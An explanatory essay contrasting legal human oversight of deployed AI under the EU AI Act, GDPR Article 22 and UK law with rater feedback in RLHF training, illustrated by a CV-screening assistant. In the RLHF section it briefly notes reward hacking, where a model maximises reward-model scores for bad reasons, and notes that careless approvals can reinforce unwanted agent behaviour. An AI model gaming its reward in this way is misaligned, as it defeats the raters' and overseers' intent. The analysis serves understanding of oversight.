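# Human oversight in law and human feedback in AI training

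## Overseers of deployed systems and raters in training

Human oversight, in the legal sense, means that competent people can monitor, understand, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. In human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and a developer uses those judgements to change the model. Companies and researchers use the terms "oversight" and "human in the loop" for both. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 require human oversight of certain systems, but a person who helped to train a model months ago cannot step in when it goes wrong in use.

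A software company might build a CV-screening assistant on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Months before release, the company pays people, called raters, to compare pairs of the model's answers. One pair might be two summaries of the same career. Summary A reads smoothly but omits a two-year gap, while summary B is clumsier but mentions it. The rater picks one and moves on to the next pair.

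After the assistant is released, an employer uses it to help hire a warehouse manager. The assistant scores four hundred applications and proposes a shortlist of twelve, which a recruiter reviews. The recruiter can reorder the list, add someone the assistant left out, or ignore the list. The recruiter is an overseer, a person whom an organisation assigns to review or supervise a deployed system.

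### Provider, deployer and high-risk use

The AI Act allots duties by role. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, outside purely personal use. So the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter and the rater are neither; they work for one or the other. (Article 3 defines dozens of terms, down to "floating-point operation". Human oversight is not one of them.)

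Many products are built on a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own systems. If the software company licenses such a model from another firm, the chain is longer, because the raters worked for that firm and may never have seen a CV.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under EU product safety law, or it can serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include hiring, where the Act covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (*AI Act Documents*). The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

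The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a tool very similar to the CV assistant. It compares CVs with job descriptions, ranks the candidates and passes a shortlist to recruiters, who can review, override or supplement it. Even with this human review, the Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. A system that only organises the contents of CVs in a database for recruiters to search falls under an exception for narrow procedural tasks. In another example, about background checks, the Commission notes that human review is formally part of the process, but the system's output heavily influences who advances.

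### Automation bias

One reason a reviewer may change so little is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring algorithms, takes its definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a recruiter rejects a strong applicant because the assistant gave her a low score. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a shortlisted candidate's safety licence has expired, but the recruiter does not check it because the assistant raised no warning. A shortlist can invite both errors at once, because when it leaves out a good applicant, it gives the recruiter wrong advice without any warning.

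Both errors occur in aviation and in monitoring tasks with older kinds of automation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks. There is also evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though how strong it is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and how far people must account for their decisions. People can make the opposite mistake and ignore a system that is right, as a recruiter who overrides everything would. Researchers call this disuse.

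Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that names a cognitive bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the Act's definition as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch, because the provider has the duty to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises at the deployer's premises, where motivation and organisation contribute to it along with screen design. For example, the software company can put a warning above the shortlist, but it has little say over how many shortlists the recruiter must clear in a morning.

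### How raters' judgements get into a model

Raters work during training, well before a system is deployed. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the language model against the reward model. Researchers had already trained systems on people's preferences, but a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues popularised the version that developers now treat as standard.

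A raw language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a raw model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers therefore first train the model to answer questions, using sample questions with good answers. This stage took roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training process later models followed. Training the reward model then took about 33,000 prompts, and the final optimisation took about 31,000.

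In a comparison, the model produces two answers to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Much of the method's appeal is that judging an answer can be easier than writing a perfect one. When several raters see the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step. Casper and colleagues formally describe each choice as a function of the rater, the answers shown and random noise, so the same rater might choose differently on another day.

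**Reward model.** The developer then trains another model to predict these choices. It is usually an adapted copy of the language model that gives each answer a single number, its score r. To get from scores to choices, developers most commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) writes in an equivalent form of this formula:

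$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent; with a two-point lead it is about 88 per cent, and with three points about 95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If the model gives A a 73 per cent chance and the rater picks B, training changes the scores more than if the rater had picked A.

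The 73 per cent figure is a prediction about raters' choices and does not measure summary A's accuracy. If raters tend to like the smooth version that skips the two-year gap, the reward model learns to score such omissions highly. The formula also assumes that one scoring function underlies all the choices, so it treats a 73 to 27 split the same way whether every rater wavers or 73 per cent of them firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

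**Optimisation.** The language model answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this stage and scores far more answers than they could read.

The reward model is only a rough substitute for the raters, though, and a language model trained to maximize its scores without restraint will find answers that score well for bad reasons. To guard against this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the probability of an answer moves away from what it was at the start of training. A weight sets how strict the penalty is. With a weight of 0.1, an answer that the model is now 100 times as likely to give as it was at the start loses about 0.46 points, so the change increases the total reward only if the score rises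 by more than that. A larger weight keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits both how much it learns from the raters and how many of the reward model's mistakes it picks up.

RLHF once dominated this phase of development, but Lambert now describes it as one part of a larger set of methods. Some developers train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Others replace many of the raters with judgements from another model, known as AI feedback. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. According to Lambert, preference training mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For the CV assistant, that would plausibly mean how warmly it describes people and how readily it speculates about them. Thousands of small choices have shaped the model by the time the recruiter opens a shortlist, and nobody can trace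 an applicant's position to any one of them.

### Where "human in the loop" and "scalable oversight" come from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three origins. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. The debate on autonomous weapons added a person who must authorise a consequential act, and machine learning added one whose interactions supply material for further training. The paper's working definition covers people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data, so it includes both the recruiter and the rater.

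*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "loop" to a diagram of remotely operated machines, where it described a literal circuit. Sensors send signals to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and a human supervisor sits on an extension of that circuit. A hiring decision has no such circuit, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to the places the information came from. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. An employer could therefore truthfully say that a recruiter is in the loop even if the recruiter receives a copy of every shortlist but cannot change any of them.

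Wilson and colleagues find a real loop in one family of AI systems, those that improve over time through people's feedback. But they write that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". The loop metaphor therefore fits training best, while the reassurance people draw from it comes from its association with the cockpit. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a product look safe. Their argument is about language, and they do not measure how common the practice is. They offer a useful test for anyone who meets the phrase: ask whether the human acts while the system is learning or while it is making decisions.

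The research term "scalable oversight" causes similar confusion. Casper and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and define it as the ability to supervise models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. They discuss raters who are tired, see too little of the situation, or are persuaded by confident wrong answers. They describe raters handing their work to chatbots as "defeating the purpose of human oversight". These concerns are all about the quality of the judgements used in training. Tools that help a rater check a difficult answer might well help a recruiter too, but the term doesn't imply a power to stop a running system. A lawyer and a machine learning researcher can therefore agree that human oversight needs to improve without agreeing on a single measure to improve it.

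AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, further blur the distinction between overseers and raters. Users often approve an agent's actions one at a time, and a developer can reuse those approvals as training data, so a single click may both authorise an action and help train the model. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if people approve actions without paying attention, later training may reinforce the behaviour they should have caught.

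### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining human roles by cause and effect instead of by the picture of a loop. A person is a gate if their act is a necessary link in every path to a decision, so the process would produce no decision if they did nothing. A person is a switch if the process would produce a decision without them, but they could prevent, modify or override the result. Baum and Laux keep the older labels, "human in the loop" for the gate and "human on the loop" for the switch.

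Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, a computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. Baum and Laux consider this a change of kind, because a human who doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 but permits it at level 6. The scale presents the change as one more step towards autonomy.

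Whether the recruiter is a gate or a switch depends on how the employer has set up the process, and on whether one means the invitations or the ranking. If no applicant hears anything until the recruiter approves the shortlist, the recruiter is a gate for invitations. This holds even if the approval is careless or routine, because it is still a necessary step. If the assistant instead sends out invitations and rejections every evening unless the recruiter steps in, the recruiter is a switch. Even in the first arrangement, the recruiter is a switch for the ranking, because the assistant produces it unaided.

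An overseer need not intervene in real time. A manager can audit last month's shortlists and adjust the settings, though too late to help those applicants. An employer can also intervene in advance, for instance by forbidding the assistant to count career gaps against anyone, as long as someone later checks the results and can change the rule.

Baum and Laux's definition of oversight requires more than being a switch. An overseer must also be systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the process and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks. A person who approves every shortlist without reading it is not an overseer, even if no shortlist can proceed without their approval. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same position.

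The claim that oversight always belongs to the switch faces an obvious difficulty. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, Article 14 of the AI Act, entitled "Human oversight", generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which makes them a gate. A recruiter who reads carefully and refuses to approve a bad shortlist also seems to be overseeing something. Baum and Laux can reply that they do not set out to interpret the Act's own terms, and that one person may hold both roles. The careful recruiter is both a gate for the invitations and a switch for the ranking. This preserves the distinction but makes it one between roles, so an inspector would have to ask what the recruiter actually does.

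Holding both roles also has a drawback, because someone who must keep the process moving is less detached from it and more exposed to automation bias. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation, or designing the interface to show where the recruiter's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Baum and Laux do not discuss RLHF, but their definitions imply that the rater is neither a gate nor a switch. The assistant ranks the four hundred applicants whether or not any rater is working that day, so the rater is not a gate. The rater also cannot act as a switch, being unable to block or change the shortlist or even know that it exists. The closest match is the employer who sets rules in advance, but Baum and Laux reserve that category for people who deal with a live process in a particular setting and can revise their choices in light of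 how it behaves. A rater who compared summaries before release meets none of these conditions. The scheme covers only systems in operation and sets aside the provider's design choices, which would include the rater's comparisons.

Retraining after release is a harder case. A manager at the provider who studies complaints about the assistant and orders a new round of training is correcting a live process, with some delay. The raters who compare answers for that round supply training data, but they do not decide that the model needs to change or when the new version is released. Their relation to the developer also suggests that they are not overseers. The developer selects them, writes their instructions and combines their verdicts. On at least one of the views Coyne distinguishes about what raters are for, the developer may also overrule them whenever it disagrees.

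| | Overseer (the recruiter) | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| When they act | While the system is in use | During training, mostly before release |
| On what | A shortlist of real applicants | Sample answers, often in pairs |
| With what power | To disregard, change or reverse the output, or to stop the system | To state a preference, which the developer may combine with others or overrule |
| For whom | The deployer | The model's developer |
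| Who is answerable | The deployer, for assigning a competent person; the provider, for a design that this person can oversee | The rater answers to the developer, which decides how to use the judgements |

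## What the law asks of a person overseeing an AI system in use

Two articles of the AI Act govern the recruiter's work on the shortlist. Article 14 requires the software company to build the CV assistant so that someone can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the employer to choose a suitable person for that role and support them. Neither article puts a duty on the recruiter personally or applies before December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also protects applicants by generally barring companies from leaving important decisions about people to a machine alone.

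### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission publishes the Act online as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks the passages that legislators changed that month. Article 14 has no such marks, so its original wording still stands.

Under paragraph 1, a provider must design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This requirement applies to the product, so the software company meets or fails it before any recruiter opens a shortlist. Carefully training and testing the system is not enough if nobody can intervene while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively", which causes much of the difficulty in enforcing the requirement.

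Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as an employer using a hiring tool to rank current staff for redundancy. Oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include rules on training data and documentation. It is therefore one safeguard among several, and the overseer does not have to catch everything. But the errors that reach the overseer are the ones the designers failed to remove, and those may well be the hardest to see.

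Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, the CV assistant could hold back every rejection until someone confirms it, or the instructions could tell the employer to have a second recruiter read a sample of rejected CVs each week. The paragraph allows either type or both, so a provider might try to rely mostly on instructions to the deployer.

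Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the assistant reads foreign qualifications poorly, and noticing when a shortlist contains none |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering, late in the afternoon, that a ranked list invites agreement |
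| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 80 means a strong applicant or only a CV that resembles the job description |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Adding an applicant whom the assistant left out |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Pausing the assistant without leaving half the applicants rejected and the rest unanswered |

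An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check whether the recruiter understands a score or stays aware of automation bias, because those are facts about the recruiter's mind. The paragraph also refers only to enabling people, so its wording, at least on a literal reading, allows for a recruiter who can override the assistant but never does.

Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own. Recital 73 of the Act calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override and for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Those mechanisms go further than Article 14, which gives the overseer the power to step in but does not require the system to help the overseer decide when.

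Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to check a match from remote biometric identification separately, each with the necessary competence, training and authority. The reason given in the recital is the serious consequences of a wrong match. To limit the burden, the recital allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry may be enough to record their checks.

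The second person adds more when the two checks are independent. If each verifier would accept one false match in five and their errors are independent, both will accept about one in 25. But if both trust the system for the same reason, the figure stays close to one in five. EU or national law may also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

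### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer would plausibly breach this by assigning oversight to a trainee who needs a manager's permission to change a shortlist. Support presumably includes time, but the Act doesn't limit how many shortlists one person may handle in a morning. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has identified.

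The employer must also follow the instructions for use and monitor how the assistant performs. If the employer has reason to think that the assistant presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also suspend use, which Article 14 makes possible but does not require. The employer must keep any of the assistant's logs that it controls for at least six months, and must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Article 26 does not entitle an applicant to have a person look at the application again.

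### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for hiring tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

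- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, the delay covers the chapter sections that contain Articles 14 and 26. Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The postponement is meant "to prevent legal uncertainty", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Transitional rules apply to systems already on the market. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

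No company has had to comply with Article 14 yet, so any account of what it requires is an interpretation. Technical standards should eventually fill in the detail, but European and international bodies were still drafting them when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared.

### Why the duty about automation bias falls on providers

Laux and Ruschemeier searched the Act's legislative history to find out why it names only automation bias. The Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 already mentioned it, but the related documents discuss bias only in general terms. The European Parliament came closest to an explanation when it warned in its opinion, citing experiments, that people may trust an AI more than their own judgement. It also worried that people who rely on AI miss chances to practise their skills, and it doubted that a human in the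 loop could always serve as a corrective. It proposed safety by design, together with meaningful oversight by trained people.

The drafters kept none of this explanation in recital 73. The history does not show why they left out algorithm aversion, for example, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate.

The Act places this duty on the provider because it borrows its structure from EU product safety law, which regulates whoever puts a product on the market. Negotiators discussed shifting much of the oversight duty towards users and deployers, but the final Article 14 does not do so. The provider therefore has the duty even though many causes of the bias lie with the deployer. The research that Laux and Ruschemeier review links the bias to workload, screen design, tiredness, conscientiousness, training, the difficulty of the task,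 the social environment and whether people must account for the outcome.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by reading the training and support requirement in Article 26(2) together with Article 14. An employer would then have to make recruiters aware of the bias to the extent that the employer controls its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

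They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty through notification alone, for example with a sentence in the manual saying that people tend to over-rely on rankings. They argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider must find out whether its measures work. The argument has force, since a warning that nobody reads does little for safety. But a provider could reply that the article requires only a design under which systems "can be effectively overseen" and overseers "are enabled" to remain aware of this tendency. On that reading, the provider must supply the means of oversight but is not responsible for how a recruiter uses them.

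Because the Act mentions only over-reliance, providers may also have an incentive to encourage too little reliance, for instance by having the assistant express doubt about its own rankings. Recruiters who then overrule good advice harm the employer and the applicants they wrongly reject. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may mention only over-reliance because legislators preferred to tolerate human mistakes as long as decisions did not shift to machines, which would put human autonomy ahead of accuracy. They offer this as a reconstruction, since the drafting record does not confirm it.

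### Why a breach is hard to prove

A provider that violates Article 14(4)(b) risks a substantial fine, but an authority would first have to show that the provider failed to enable awareness of automation bias. Although courts do establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that one decision rarely reveals a bias. A recruiter who approves a poor shortlist may have deferred to the AI assistant, or may have read every CV and agreed with its choices. Psychologists usually demonstrate automation bias through experiments that cover many decisions, and re-enacting a company's hiring process for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive.

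A standard psychological test for automation bias might help one day, but researchers still dispute how well even the Implicit Association Test, a well-known measure of unconscious bias, predicts what people do. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only viable route for now. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about automation bias and check the logs for signs of inattention, such as a recruiter approving a shortlist drawn from four hundred applications nine seconds after opening it.

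Even then, someone has to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier work by Langer and colleagues, in which a provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the promised 80, but one more woman on the list would make the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably decide that the numbers are too small to prove anything. EU discrimination law sets no fixed threshold either, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics. If nobody can say whether the shortlist was fair, it is hard to show that automation bias led the recruiter to accept an unfair one.

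Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude from its own assessment that a tool in an Annex III area is not high-risk, which exempts the tool from Article 14's oversight duty. One ground covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review", even though automation bias can make that review worthless.

As a remedy, Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. They chose standards because they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Legislators did amend it a year later, but left Article 14 unchanged.

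### Article 22 GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The AI Act's provisions concern the conditions under which a person oversees a system, while Article 22 GDPR concerns whether a person really takes the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

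The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by adding an employee who signs off whatever the computer proposes. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

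The Court rejected that defence. It held that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a credit score. The calculation was automated profiling, meaning that software used personal data to evaluate someone. The Court also found that the score affected people significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

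The Court was worried that SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions if its score counted only as preparation. OQ could not then learn from SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and the bank generally does not have that information. The ruling did not make all scoring unlawful. According to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception.

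The judgment matters for oversight because the Court treated the score as the decision even though a human at the bank was involved. The Court relied on how closely refusals followed low scores, and did not examine how carefully bank staff read applications. If the recruiter nearly always accepts the twelve names that the assistant proposes, the 388 rejections look much like the refusal of OQ's loan. But the Court also stressed that three parties were involved and that the agency and the bank could each say the other was responsible. An employer that runs the assistant itself has less room to shift responsibility, so a court might see less need to treat the score as the decision, and could instead ask directly whether the recruiter decided anything.

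Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly, to mean that a decision can count as automated when it rests decisively on an earlier automated output, even if the person responsible has real power to decide. An employer could then comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities were more hopeful, writing in a joint opinion on the draft Act that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. The two positions are compatible if compliance with Article 22 depends on how the person exercises the oversight. Neither law specifies how much involvement is enough, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision.

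Authorities can still act in clear cases. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and a duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority found no adequate human review. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

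### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

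This wording makes it harder to rely on token approval, because the definition includes the quality of the human's involvement. The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, which requires only that the process give a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A recruiter who approves every list unread would pass the weaker test, because they could have rejected the list, but under the general test the employer would have to explain why the approval was meaningful.

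But failing the test now has fewer consequences. For most decisions, the UK has moved from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Strict limits remain on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Otherwise a company may automate the decision if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An applicant may therefore get a human judgement only by requesting one after a rejection. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removes the existing right for all decisions that do not use sensitive data. Ministers can also declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

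The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) advises organisations to identify the decision, its effect and the human involvement together, because a mistake about one leads to a mistake about the others. With the CV assistant, for example, the recruiter is clearly involved if the employer thinks of the decision as choosing a warehouse manager, but if the decision is to leave 388 people off the shortlist, the recruiter may not have looked at any of them.

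The ICO found this kind of mistake among employers. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* says many had described their tools as decision support. Thirty conversations cannot show how common the problem is nationally, but they show that an employer's description of its process is poor evidence of whether its decisions are solely automated. In November 2026 the ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still "forthcoming", according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

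### The case for requiring a person

*Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, finds three arguments in the literature for relying on human oversight. People can correct bias and errors in a system's output. They can also be held accountable, which matters because an AI system has no legal liability. And they can bring empathy and context to a case, for instance by understanding that an applicant spent a two-year gap caring for a parent. The article concludes that the Act acknowledges these hopes but only partly puts them into practice.

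The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still review an output before it takes effect (TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

The same report criticizes twelve assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, have a suitable way to override the system, and know what to do. Such criticism is usually used to argue against relying on people, but it also helps the Act's defenders, because the Act requires companies to provide authority, training and an override rather than assuming they exist. If an employer assigns oversight to a recruiter without that authority, the employer has broken the rule, so the failure does not show that the rule was unrealistic.

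Article 14's vague wording can also be defended, because the article must cover systems as different as a CV assistant, a credit-scoring system and a camera that identifies faces. A fixed reading time or a compulsory second opinion would suit only some of these. Laux and Ruschemeier, despite their criticism, agree that prescribing specific measures in advance for every use would miss important features of the setting.

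A law cannot guarantee that a trained person with authority and a working override will notice the system's errors. The Act's approach depends on the person noticing them, and so does the first argument in *Better together*. The argument from empathy depends on this less, because an applicant may have a claim to a human hearing even if the hearing does not make the decision more accurate.

### Four aims

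The legal texts bind different people and use different tests, but they support four aims that can be used to judge any form of human involvement.

1. Preventing harm and discrimination. Article 14(2) names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the GDPR's recital 71 warns of discriminatory effects. The test is whether people are better off with the human involved than without.

2. A person able to understand and override. This comes from Article 14(4). It requires knowledge of the system's limits as well as a working control, since a recruiter who cannot tell a bad ranking from a good one has little use for the power to change it.

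3. A real human judgement for the individual affected. Article 22 GDPR, the SCHUFA judgment and the UK test all point to this aim. An accurate system does not meet it on its own, and neither does a person who checks the system's average performance but never considers the applicant's case.

4. A competent person with authority who can answer for the outcome. Article 26(2) supplies the competence and the authority. Answering for the outcome is partly an inference, because the Act places its duties on companies and not on the recruiter. The two halves belong together, however. Someone who must answer for a system without the authority to change it becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the system.

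## What the law says about human feedback in training

The AI Act treats raters' work mainly as data preparation. A provider that trains a high-risk system on people's judgements must manage and document how it collects them. But it does not have to give raters any say over the finished system, and the Act sets no minimum standard for their accuracy. The Act also lets a provider meet its oversight duty through measures "built" into a system before sale, but the rest of Article 14 makes it hard to argue that RLHF is one of them. China regulates labelling more directly than the AI Act does.

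### Labelling under Article 10

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Paragraph 2, as given on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data management practices that suit the system's purpose, including practices for "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". A rater's choice between two career summaries therefore falls into the same category as the removal of duplicate CVs. The article does not require the labeller to be a person, so the same duties would apply if the software company replaced every rater with AI feedback.

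The article's application to RLHF is slightly less obvious. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and raters' comparisons are used directly to fit only the reward model, which customers never receive. A provider could argue that the comparisons are therefore not training data for the product. But Article 10(1) refers to "techniques involving the training of AI models with data", which describes the training of both the reward model and the product's model, and a rule on data quality would achieve little if a provider could avoid it by training one extra model.

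Under paragraph 3, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". An X-ray label is wrong if it marks a tumour where there is none. Errors are harder to define in a comparison. A rater who prefers the smooth summary that skips the two-year gap has made a mistake if asked which summary is more accurate, but not if asked which reads better.

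Paragraph 2(d) may help here, because it requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". On a strict reading, the software company would have to record whether its comparisons measure accuracy, readability or simply what raters like. Article 10 is in the same part of the Act as Article 14 and therefore applies to hiring tools only from December 2027, so no regulator has had to decide how strict this requirement is.

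The representativeness rule concerns the people the provider intends the system to be used on, here the applicants. The data might need to include enough CVs from older workers, for example, but the rule doesn't set any age requirement for raters. Raters' leanings matter under a different item, which requires providers to examine data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. If raters consistently preferred warmer descriptions of men's careers, the software company would have to look for that pattern and address it.

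Article 10 does not require a minimum rate of agreement between raters, a second rater for difficult pairs, or any limit on how fast raters work. It also has no equivalent of Article 26(2), which requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. These omissions can reasonably be defended because Article 10 regulates the quality of the data, so a provider can breach it if careless raters produce bad data. But this offers little protection for judgements of taste, where nobody can say what an error is.

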